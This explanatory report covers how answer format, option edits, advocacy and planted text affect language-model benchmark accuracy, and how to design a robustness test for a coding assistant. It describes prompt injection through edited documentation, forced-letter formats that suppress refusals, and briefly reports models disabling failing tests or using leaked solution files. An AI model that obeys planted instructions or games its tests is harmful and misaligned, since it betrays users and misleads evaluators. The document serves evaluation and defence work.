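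Reordering the options seems to change models' answers more than most changes of wording do. Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (*Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, 2026) measured how often models gave their most common answer across versions of the same question. On three multiple-choice tests with fixed answers, this share averaged 0.938 when the instructions were paraphrased, 0.827 when numbers or symbols replaced the option letters, and 0.485 when the options were reordered. The last figure may be too low. The researchers describe matching replaced labels to the original options, but don't describe doing the same for reordered options. If they compared only letters, a model that kept choosing the right answer after it moved would have counted as inconsistent.

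Reordering the answer options hardly affects the accuracy of strong reasoning models. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) shuffled the five options of 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test. GPT-5 scored 98.8% before and 98.7% after, and Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were equally stable. Shuffling changed whether two small models answered correctly on 25% to 30% of the questions, but about as many answers became right as became wrong. The accuracy of one of them, DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B, went from 56.7% to 57.5%.

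An attacker who could choose the worse order for each question would do much more damage. DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B got only 42% of the questions right in both orders, compared with almost 99% for GPT-5. But even when nothing changed between attempts, the DeepSeek model gave the same answer all five times on only 35% of the questions. Much of the fall to 42% is therefore random variation. A tester who searches for the worst order should repeat the original order equally often for comparison.

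*Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) also reports averages that stayed stable while individual answers changed. In a test of social bias that included "unknown" as an option, the model chose it between 92.6% and 95.4% of the time, depending on the option's position. But on 7.8% of the questions, position alone determined whether the model chose "unknown".

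### Small differences on one subject

Letter preference can also make two models appear to differ. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained two copies of Qwen3.5-9B on matching sets of documents, one giving Spain's capital as Madrid and the other as Beijing. The copies scored 73.3% and 73.0% on MMLU.

On one MMLU subject, Moral Scenarios, the difference depended heavily on the order of the options. Each question describes two actions and asks which are clearly wrong, so the options are the four possible combinations of verdicts. Across four orders, the copy trained on the false capital scored anywhere from 13.3 points below the other copy to 8.4 points above it. In the original order, removing letter preference reduced the difference to 0.9 points.

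Training changed how often the models chose D. The original model chose it 24.2% of the time, the copy trained on the true capital 40.6%, and the copy trained on the false one 28.8%. Someone who tested only one order of the answers could easily have concluded that a falsehood about Spain had harmed or even improved the model's moral judgment.

Some differences remain after reordering. In elementary mathematics, the copy trained on the false capital did worse in all four orders, by an average of 3.0 points (95% interval 1.3 to 4.8). But a gap of a few points on one subject in a single order is weak evidence that interference has changed a model's knowledge.

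### Misleading options

Kodavali and Singh tested edits to both questions and options on twelve open-weight models with between 1 and 14 billion parameters. The table shows the average drops, calculated from their published scores (a minus sign means that accuracy rose):

| Edit | MMLU (points) | MMLU-Pro (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Typos in half of the question's words | 6.1 | 3.7 |
| Wrong option replaced with "None of these" | −2.7 | −1.0 |
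| Wrong option replaced with "All of the above" | 13.6 | −0.1 |
| Wrong option replaced with "Both A and B" or similar | 21.2 | 0.7 |
| Right option replaced with "None of these" | 42.2 | 26.8 |

The MMLU-Pro column leaves out two small Gemma models. They scored 7% and 9% on clean questions, but 22% and 29% when a tenth of the words had typos. This is more likely due to a faulty clean run than to robustness, which is how Kodavali and Singh interpret it.

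On MMLU, the options "All of the above" and "Both A and B" lowered accuracy more than heavy typos did, although the question and the right answer stayed the same. These phrases refer to other options, so a model that finds two options plausible may prefer the one that seems to cover both. The smallest models lost the most accuracy. Llama-3.2-1B fell from 46.0% to 5.9% with "All of the above", far below chance, while phi-4, the largest model tested, fell only from 76.9% to 74.7%. Because "All of the above" was always option D, a preference for that letter may have contributed to the losses.

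The same edits hardly affected MMLU-Pro. One confusing option may matter less among MMLU-Pro's ten than among MMLU's four. The MMLU-Pro prompts also included five worked examples, while the MMLU prompts had none, and the examples may have made the models less likely to choose an odd phrase.

Replacing a wrong option with "None of these" slightly raised accuracy on both tests, probably because the phrase was easier to rule out than the option it replaced. On MUSR, which tests reasoning about stories and has fewer options, many models seemed to choose the phrase whatever the other options were, so higher accuracy when it was the right answer is no sign of better reasoning. Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy, for example, fell from 34.4% to 13.8% when "None of these" was wrong and rose to 66.7% when it was right.

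### When the right answer is "none of the above"

Removing the right answer lowers accuracy the most because the model has to reject every specific answer instead of picking the most plausible one. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested 28 models on MMLU questions. Average accuracy fell from 73.8% to 35.0% when "None of the above" replaced the right answer, but only to 67.4% when it replaced a wrong one. Six models scored below the chance level of 25%, so they were avoiding "None of the above" rather than guessing.

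The effect varied widely by subject. Accuracy fell by 18% in college mathematics, 20% in high school mathematics, 61.3% in questions on human aging and 66.3% in business ethics. (The paper's abstract gives smaller drops, 14.6% for mathematics and 48.1% for business ethics. The larger figures may be shares of the original accuracy and the smaller ones percentage points.)

Tam and colleagues suggest that a model can solve a mathematics problem first and then find that the answer isn't listed. In business ethics, the model has to compare the options with one another, and the next best option can look right when the best one has been removed.

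In some cases the next best answer may be right. Tam and colleagues cite a question about an unborn animal that has developed the basic structure of its kind. The answer is "a fetus", but without that option, "an embryo" becomes a reasonable choice. They used GPT-4o to filter out such questions, but its judgments matched human ones on only 72.4% of a sample, so some unsuitable questions probably remained. Flawed questions may account for part of the large drop in accuracy on business ethics.

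The wording also matters. Llama 8B chose the right answer 32.3% of the time when that answer was worded "None of the above", but only 13.4% when it was worded "Answer not found". Training on examples raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 28.5% to 57.7% when the phrase was right, but lowered it from 64.1% to 54.7% when the phrase was wrong, because part of what the model learned was to choose the phrase more often.

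People find these questions harder too. Tam and colleagues cite an experiment in which students' average scores fell from 61.4% to 41.8% when "none of the above" was the right answer.

How much accuracy a model loses depends on how plausible the wrong options are. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) tested Jev and similar models on questions where "none of the above" was the only correct option. The models chose it 93% to 100% of the time when the other options came from unrelated questions. When the other options were the question's own wrong answers, they chose it 79% to 88% of the time on HotpotQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, but only 7% to 37% on cases from the European Court of Human Rights.

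Newer models still have this weakness. Eltahir and colleagues deleted the right answer and told eleven models that they could answer "none". The models still gave a wrong answer between 12% and 97.5% of the time, depending on the model.

### Why the instruction-following result is not comparable

Kodavali and Singh also tested a free-form task, IFEval, which checks whether a response follows instructions such as a word limit. Performance fell by only 2.85%, much less than under most of their MMLU edits. The two formats received different changes, so the smaller drop does not necessarily mean that free-form answers are more robust.

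The researchers added typos to the multiple-choice questions or altered the options, while the right answer kept its meaning or became "None of these". On IFEval, they changed the instructions themselves. A request for exactly two responses became a request for four, and a ban on commas became a ban on semicolons. A model got full marks if it followed the new instruction. The IFEval changes test whether a model does equally well on a slightly different task, without noise or misleading text.

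At least one of the changed prompts also contradicts itself. It requires an answer in all lowercase letters and then forbids lowercase letters, while the grader checks for capitals. Some of the small loss may therefore come from faulty prompts. A fair comparison would add the same typos to the questions in both formats, as *Brittlebench* did.

### Arguing for one wrong option

An attacker can argue for a wrong answer in either format, whereas editing the list of options is possible only in multiple-choice tests. In Xie and colleagues' experiment, such arguments lowered accuracy by about twice as many points on multiple-choice tests as on free-form tasks. A multiple-choice question gives the attacker a short list of wrong answers that the test's writers have already tried to make plausible, so the attacker only has to pick one and defend it. An attacker who can see the model's probabilities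 can choose the most probable wrong answer, which needs the smallest increase to overtake the right one.

An attacker only has to change a single decision to make a model lose all the marks for a multiple-choice question, whereas a free-form task requires the attacker to think of a wrong answer that is convincing and certain to lose marks. For example, a clumsy program that still runs isn't enough.

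A list of options also helps the attacker when a team of agents votes, because agents persuaded by the same argument all choose the same wrong option instead of splitting their votes among several.

Adding more answer options does not seem to protect against advocacy, which lowered accuracy about as much on MMLU-Pro as on MMLU. This may be because extra options also give the attacker more wrong answers to choose from.

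In *Too Easily Fooled?*, Guo, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that hidden instructions can make models fail even very easy multiple-choice arithmetic. The format can also weaken a model's safeguards. Models refuse less often when they have to choose among listed options, according to *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* by Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026).

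## Choosing tasks for a robustness test

The task that loses the most accuracy varies with the attack, so an evaluator can't just pick the benchmark with the largest published drop. In a sound test, the evaluator first considers how people will use the system and who might interfere with it, then chooses the tasks, scoring rules and number of questions before running any attack.

Official guidance covers these steps for ordinary tests, but not yet for adversarial ones. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, published *Best Practice* in July 2026, but it does not cover adversarial testing. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has asked for comments on a draft of a similar guide in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026). Much of the published advice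 also applies to robustness tests.

### The use and the threat

When a programmer asks a coding assistant to change a program, the assistant may look up package documentation, web pages and bug reports before it writes the code. Strangers can edit some of those pages, so an attacker can plant text in what the assistant reads but can't change the programmer's request.

The International Network advises evaluators to decide why they are testing and then define exactly what they want to measure. Here, the aim might be to measure how often planted text stops the assistant from delivering working code. Scores on clean inputs are a poor guide for choosing between two assistants. In the tests by Romanou and colleagues, a single kind of edit changed how models ranked in 63% of cases.

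Construct validity is the degree to which a score supports the claim people base on it. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review the construct validity of 445 language-model benchmarks. Only about half of the papers included an argument that their benchmark was a valid measure, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. A claim about text planted in documentation needs a test where the model reads documentation, which most existing benchmarks don't include.

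The evaluator should also test the whole assistant, not just the model inside it. The Singapore AI Safety Institute argues for this in *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) because people use applications built on models. A filter that removes suspicious text, or a compiler that catches broken code, can greatly change the result.

### Tasks for the coding assistant

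The tasks should produce the same kind of output as the real use, and each kind of interference needs at least one task that it can damage. A reasonable set for the coding assistant would be:

| Task | Output | Interference | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a program with the help of package documentation | Code | False information, typos and stray spaces | Hidden tests |
| The same, with instructions planted in the documentation | Code | Recast task | Hidden tests, plus a check for the planted task |
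| Choose the best of four packages | Letter | Advocacy of an inferior option | Answer key |
| Answer questions about the documentation, with and without options | Letter or short answer | False information | Answer key or reference answer |
| Explain the cause of a bug | Several paragraphs | False information | Fact by fact |

The evaluator should record running time and token use as well, because an attack that only delays the assistant won't affect its accuracy.

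The documentation questions are a paired-format test. The other tasks differ in subject and difficulty as well as format, so only this pair can measure how much the answer options themselves affect accuracy loss. Earlier paired tests found differences between formats ranging from almost none to fourfold, and that range is too wide to base a correction on.

An evaluator needs to choose the wrong options in the multiple-choice task carefully, because a list of options does little to protect a model from a planted falsehood that is one of them. The evaluator could include the attacker's answer among the options in a random half of the questions and report accuracy separately for each half.

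Testing on MMLU alone would miss most of the risks to this assistant. MMLU questions come with no documentation to corrupt. The graded answer is a letter, so the score doesn't measure whether the model copies split words into code, calls invented functions or writes a program that solves the wrong problem. A model that knows the subject well could keep a high MMLU score and still install any package a web page recommends.

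Testing only on HumanEval would exaggerate the damage from typos and stray spaces. Part of each prompt is code, so an edit can make the task impossible. The model also gets no chance to repair its answer, whereas a real assistant can often run the program, read the error message and delete a stray space from the code. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, syntax errors hardly affected a team that ran its code through a compiler. All-or-nothing scoring is fair if the programmer uses the code unchanged, but too harsh if the programmer can fix an error in ten seconds.

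HumanEval can also understate harm. Its tests check whether a function returns the right output, so code that works but sends data to a stranger would pass. The table therefore includes a separate check for the planted task.

### Scoring rules

The evaluator should write down what counts as a correct answer before seeing any results under attack. Otherwise they could easily choose, even by accident, a rule that makes one task look fragile.

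An attack's success rate can depend heavily on how success is defined. In *Are All Prompt Components Value-Neutral?*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025) attacked prompts for several tasks and reported a success rate for each, but their definition of success varied by task. On medical questions, an attack succeeded if the output no longer contained the right answer. On translation, it succeeded if the BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, fell below 20. On code, GPT-4o judged whether the program was correct.

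Their own attack, at its best, succeeded on 81% of translations and 66% of programs. A lower BLEU threshold would have produced fewer successes on translation, so these rates don't show that translation is more fragile than programming. The formula also divides by all samples, including any the model would have failed without an attack. Measuring the drop from clean accuracy avoids this second problem, but the result still depends on the threshold.

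Bean and colleagues recommend testing whether a model can follow the required output format, and allowing retries, so that evaluators don't mistake a formatting failure for a lack of ability. In a robustness test, the evaluator should run this check both with and without the attack, since the attack may affect only the model's formatting.

### When the grader makes the mistake

Hidden tests can grade programs, but explanations and many short answers need a person or a judge model to grade them. The choice of judge can affect the results more than the attack does. Piercy and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini rate the same free-form answers from 0 to 100. The two judges' average ratings differed by up to 14.7 points, and accuracy differed by up to 11.9 points when ratings of 80 or more counted as correct.

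The two judges applied different standards, but each was consistent, so repeating the grading would not have revealed the problem. When the researchers ran the same judge three times, the results typically varied by 0.03 points and never by more than 0.65.

Subtracting a fixed amount from the more generous judge's scores wouldn't solve this either. On one set of video questions, the two judges' average ratings were 58.2 and 58.0, but their accuracy figures were 22.6% and 30.2%. They evidently spread their ratings differently around the threshold of 80.

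Ferreira and colleagues found that the company that made the judge mattered more than the judge's size. They judged biographies with a panel of one Google model and two OpenAI models of different sizes. Giving the writers unusual personas, such as a Zen master who speaks in riddles, appeared to make the biographies less accurate, but the effect was statistically significant only in the Google judge's scores, so a study with one judge could have reached either conclusion.

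A judge with constant error rates still distorts the measured drop in accuracy. Suppose it rejects 5% of right answers and accepts 10% of wrong ones. If true accuracy falls from 80% to 60%, measured accuracy falls from 78% to 61%, so a 20-point loss is measured as 17 points. Suppose the attack also influences the judge, so that it accepts 20% of wrong answers in the attacked condition. Measured accuracy under attack is then 65% instead of 61%, and the same loss is measured as 13 points.

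An attack could influence the grader in several ways. The assistant might copy a planted sentence such as "this solution has passed review" into its explanation, where the judge reads it. If the judge looks up facts in the same poisoned documentation, it may accept the same falsehood. A simple program that extracts the first answer it finds would also mark a response wrong if the assistant first quoted the attacker's answer in order to reject it. Ferreira and colleagues had their program take the last stated answer for this reason. They also prevented it from reading the verdict "unsupported" as "supported".

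Programs need tests that the assistant can't access. The International Network warns that models sometimes disable failing tests or find solution files left in the test environment. For written answers, the judge should see the question, a trusted reference answer and the response, but not the poisoned documents. Someone should also check the reference answers, because even widely used benchmarks can contain errors. Piercy and colleagues corrected 20.5% of the answer key in LVBench, a widely used video benchmark.

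The International Network also recommends comparing a judge's verdicts with human verdicts on a representative sample, and suggests using several judges and measuring how often they agree. The judges should come from different companies. The sample that humans grade should include both clean and attacked answers, because a judge that is reliable on clean answers may not be reliable on attacked ones.

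An audit of a model judge's grading should also include answers that the judge accepted. In *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro graded answers to questions that most people find easy. Claude Fable 5.2, a model from another company, then reviewed the answers that Gemini had marked wrong and flagged only 3% of them as possibly correct. This is good evidence that Gemini rarely rejected right answers, but it doesn't show how many wrong answers Gemini accepted.

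An evaluator can test the grader directly by inserting the planted text into answers known to be right or wrong. If the verdicts change, the attack affects the grader.

### How many questions to ask

Comparing the accuracy drops on two tasks requires four measurements, because each task must be tested with and without the attack. Each measurement has its own sampling error, so the comparison needs more questions than people tend to expect.

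Suppose all four accuracies are near p and each comes from its own sample of n questions. The standard error of the difference between the drops is then √[4p(1 − p)/n]. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ at the usual 5% significance level, the evaluator needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 4p(1 − p) / δ²

questions for each accuracy. The chance of detecting a real difference is known as the power of the test. With p = 0.72, the formula simplifies to 6.3/δ²:

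| True difference between the drops (points) | Questions for each accuracy |
|---|---|
| 20 | About 160 |
| 10 | About 630 |
| 5 | About 2,500 |

HumanEval has 164 problems, barely enough to detect a difference of 20 points. With 100 questions for each accuracy estimate, as in the experiment by Xie and colleagues, the chance of detecting one that large would be only about 60%.

Using the same questions with and without the attack lowers these numbers. A question that is hard without the attack is usually hard with it, and this shared difficulty cancels out when the evaluator subtracts one result from the other. The only questions that matter are those whose result changes. If a share b turns from right to wrong and a share g from wrong to right, the drop is b − g and its variance is

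[b + g − (b − g)²] / n.

Suppose an attack makes 28% of programs fail and fixes 3%, for a drop of 25 points. On a multiple-choice task, it makes 8% of the answers wrong and corrects 3%, for a drop of 5 points. Detecting the 20-point difference between these drops now takes about 70 questions per task instead of 160. For drops of 10 and 5 points, again with 3% of answers corrected, it takes about 810 questions per task instead of 2,500. The size of the reduction depends on how many answers change, which the evaluator can estimate from a small trial run.

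A paired-format test can save even more, because each question gives four results. The evaluator can calculate the difference between the two formats' drops for each question, then average those differences. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the same kind of question-by-question comparison between two models.

Extra wordings of the same question add less information than new questions. With 100 questions in five wordings each and a correlation of 0.5 between answers to the same question, the 500 answers are equivalent to about 167 independent ones, so treating all 500 as independent makes the error bars too small. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for such comparisons, cites Miller for the finding that correct standard errors can be more than three times as large as the ones researchers usually report.

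The standard remedy is to resample whole questions, with all their wordings, when calculating an interval. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) takes this approach and adds a useful check by comparing two samples from the same model under the same conditions. In a robustness test, the evaluator would run the clean condition twice to see how large a drop can arise by chance, without an attack.

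The right interval also depends on what the evaluator is claiming. NIST's *New Report* on statistical models for evaluation (2026) distinguishes accuracy on a fixed benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. If the claim concerns only the 164 problems in HumanEval, the choice of problems adds no uncertainty, and repeated runs can make the interval very narrow. A claim about programming in general needs a wider interval, because repeated runs can't reduce the uncertainty that comes from having only 164 problems.

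An evaluator who refines an attack by trial and error needs still more questions. The International Network advises evaluators to adjust prompts on different questions from those they use for the final result, and the same should apply to attacks. As a rule of thumb, it suggests reserving 20% to 30% of the questions for the final test, although it stresses that absolute numbers matter more than percentages. That would leave only 33 to 49 HumanEval problems for the final test, so it would be better to refine the attack on another set of programming problems and keep all of HumanEval for the final test.

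### Average and worst-case results

The International Network recommends using mean accuracy to measure typical performance and worst-case statistics to assess risk. A test of the coding assistant needs both, because the assistant's inputs will include many harmless typos and a few deliberate attacks.

A worst-case result can look bad by chance alone. Suppose an assistant solves each problem 90% of the time and planted text has no effect on it. If it is tested on five wordings of the attack, it will solve a given problem all five times only about 59% of the time. The evaluator should therefore run the clean version as many times as the attacked version, as in a search for the worst option order. To find the single most damaging attack across all questions, the evaluator can choose it using half of the questions and measure its effect on the other half.

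Kelly and colleagues measured this kind of consistency without an attacker. Each of the 136 question families in their benchmark has an original and three variants, with changes such as new names, reordered clauses or a different picture layout. In one family, models count objects in a picture, such as coffee mugs without steam. Each of 18 models answered every question six times.

The researchers then estimated the chance that a model gets all four questions in a family right on four tries each, or 16 correct answers in a row. If cⱼ of the six answers to question j are right, the estimate is

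C(c₁, 4)/C(6, 4) × C(c₂, 4)/C(6, 4) × C(c₃, 4)/C(6, 4) × C(c₄, 4)/C(6, 4).

A model that makes one mistake in a family's 24 answers has an ordinary accuracy of 96%, but its consistency score for that family is 5/15, or 33%, because a random choice of four answers from the six would include the mistake two-thirds of the time.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but their consistency scores averaged 85.8%. If a model were right 97% of the time and its errors were independent, it would get 16 answers in a row right only 61% of the time. The actual scores were much higher, so the errors must have been concentrated in a few families, where trying again would often not help.

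These results probably overstate how unreliable models are on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions and variants that at least one model in a test panel had failed. The method still suits a robustness test. An evaluator could write four versions of a planted falsehood, run each several times and report the consistency score with and without the attack.

Two assistants with the same average accuracy can differ greatly in consistency. One might solve the same half of the problems under every attack wording, while another solves every problem under half of the wordings. Both score 50%, but an attacker who can try several wordings will eventually make the second assistant fail on every problem.

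Romanou and colleagues separate these cases by measuring how much of the variation in a model's results is due to the questions and how much is due to the wording. In their tests, wording accounted for up to half of the variation. They ran each prompt only once, so the share attributed to wording also includes random changes that would have occurred without any edit.

### Reporting the results

Bean and colleagues found that only 16% of benchmark papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. A robustness test especially needs them, because each drop combines the errors of two accuracies. These invented results for the coding assistant come from 400 items per task, each tried with and without false information in the documentation:

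| Task | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) | Chance level (%) | Drop in points (95% interval) | Normalised drop in % (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programs | 80 | 62 | 0 | 18 (14–22) | 22.5 (17–28) |
| Questions without options | 78 | 66 | 0 | 12 (8–16) | 15.4 (10–20) |
| The same questions with options | 88 | 79 | 25 | 9 (5–13) | 14.3 (9–20) |

(The intervals assume that the attack also turned 3% of the answers to each task from wrong to right.)

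Accuracy on the questions fell three points more without answer options than with them, but the normalised drops, which allow for guessing, are almost the same, so the answer format made little difference here. Accuracy on the programming tasks fell six points more than on the questions without options (95% interval about 0 to 12). This suggests that programming was more vulnerable, but even with 400 items, the difference could be negligible.

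The evaluator could then look at why the programs failed. If most of them called a function that existed only in the planted text, the assistant had believed the falsehood. If most contained a stray character that a compiler would catch, the drop in accuracy is weak evidence of how the assistant would perform with a compiler. Evaluators can't distinguish these cases from the average alone, which is one reason the International Network advises them to keep full records of the inputs, outputs and judge verdicts.

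The report should also state the model version, the settings, the number of attack wordings and whether each figure is an average or a worst case. It should also state how much access the attacker had, because a drop in accuracy caused by one planted sentence is more worrying than the same drop caused by an attacker who controls every document.

### The case for keeping multiple choice

Multiple-choice tests are cheap to run, easy to repeat, and don't need a judge model. An attack can't change the answer key, although it can still cause errors in the program that extracts the letter from the response. Large question sets are also available, such as MMLU, which has nearly 16,000 questions, more than enough to detect a 5-point difference. HumanEval has too few, even though reusing questions reduces the number needed. Bean and colleagues say multiple choice is easy to score but models can game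 it, while free text is more realistic but harder and more expensive to grade.

Multiple choice is also the more sensitive test for some threats. For example, arguing for a wrong option tends to lower accuracy more when the options are listed. An assistant that chooses between packages faces this situation, so a list of four packages is a realistic test for it.

Evaluators can reduce the weaknesses of the multiple-choice format without writing new questions. One way is answer pooling, which combines the options from several questions. Eltahir and colleagues made a pooled test harder just by increasing the number of questions per group from three to six, and grading still needed no judge. The share of groups that Qwen3-32B got entirely right fell from 35% to 9%, although its accuracy on individual questions fell only from 70% to 64%.

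Another way is to hide the options until the end. Piercy and colleagues had agents search a video for evidence before showing them the options and asking for a letter. In all 18 combinations of agent and benchmark, accuracy was within 3.4 points of what it was when the agents had the options from the start. The agents could still guess or eliminate options at the end, but they couldn't use the options to guide their search.

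This method would suit the questions about documentation. The assistant would read the poisoned pages and write down its findings before seeing the answer options, then choose one for the program to grade. The method can't replace the programming tasks, because choosing a letter doesn't test whether the code works. But it uses few enough resources to run on every new version of the assistant, with the full programming tests run before each release.
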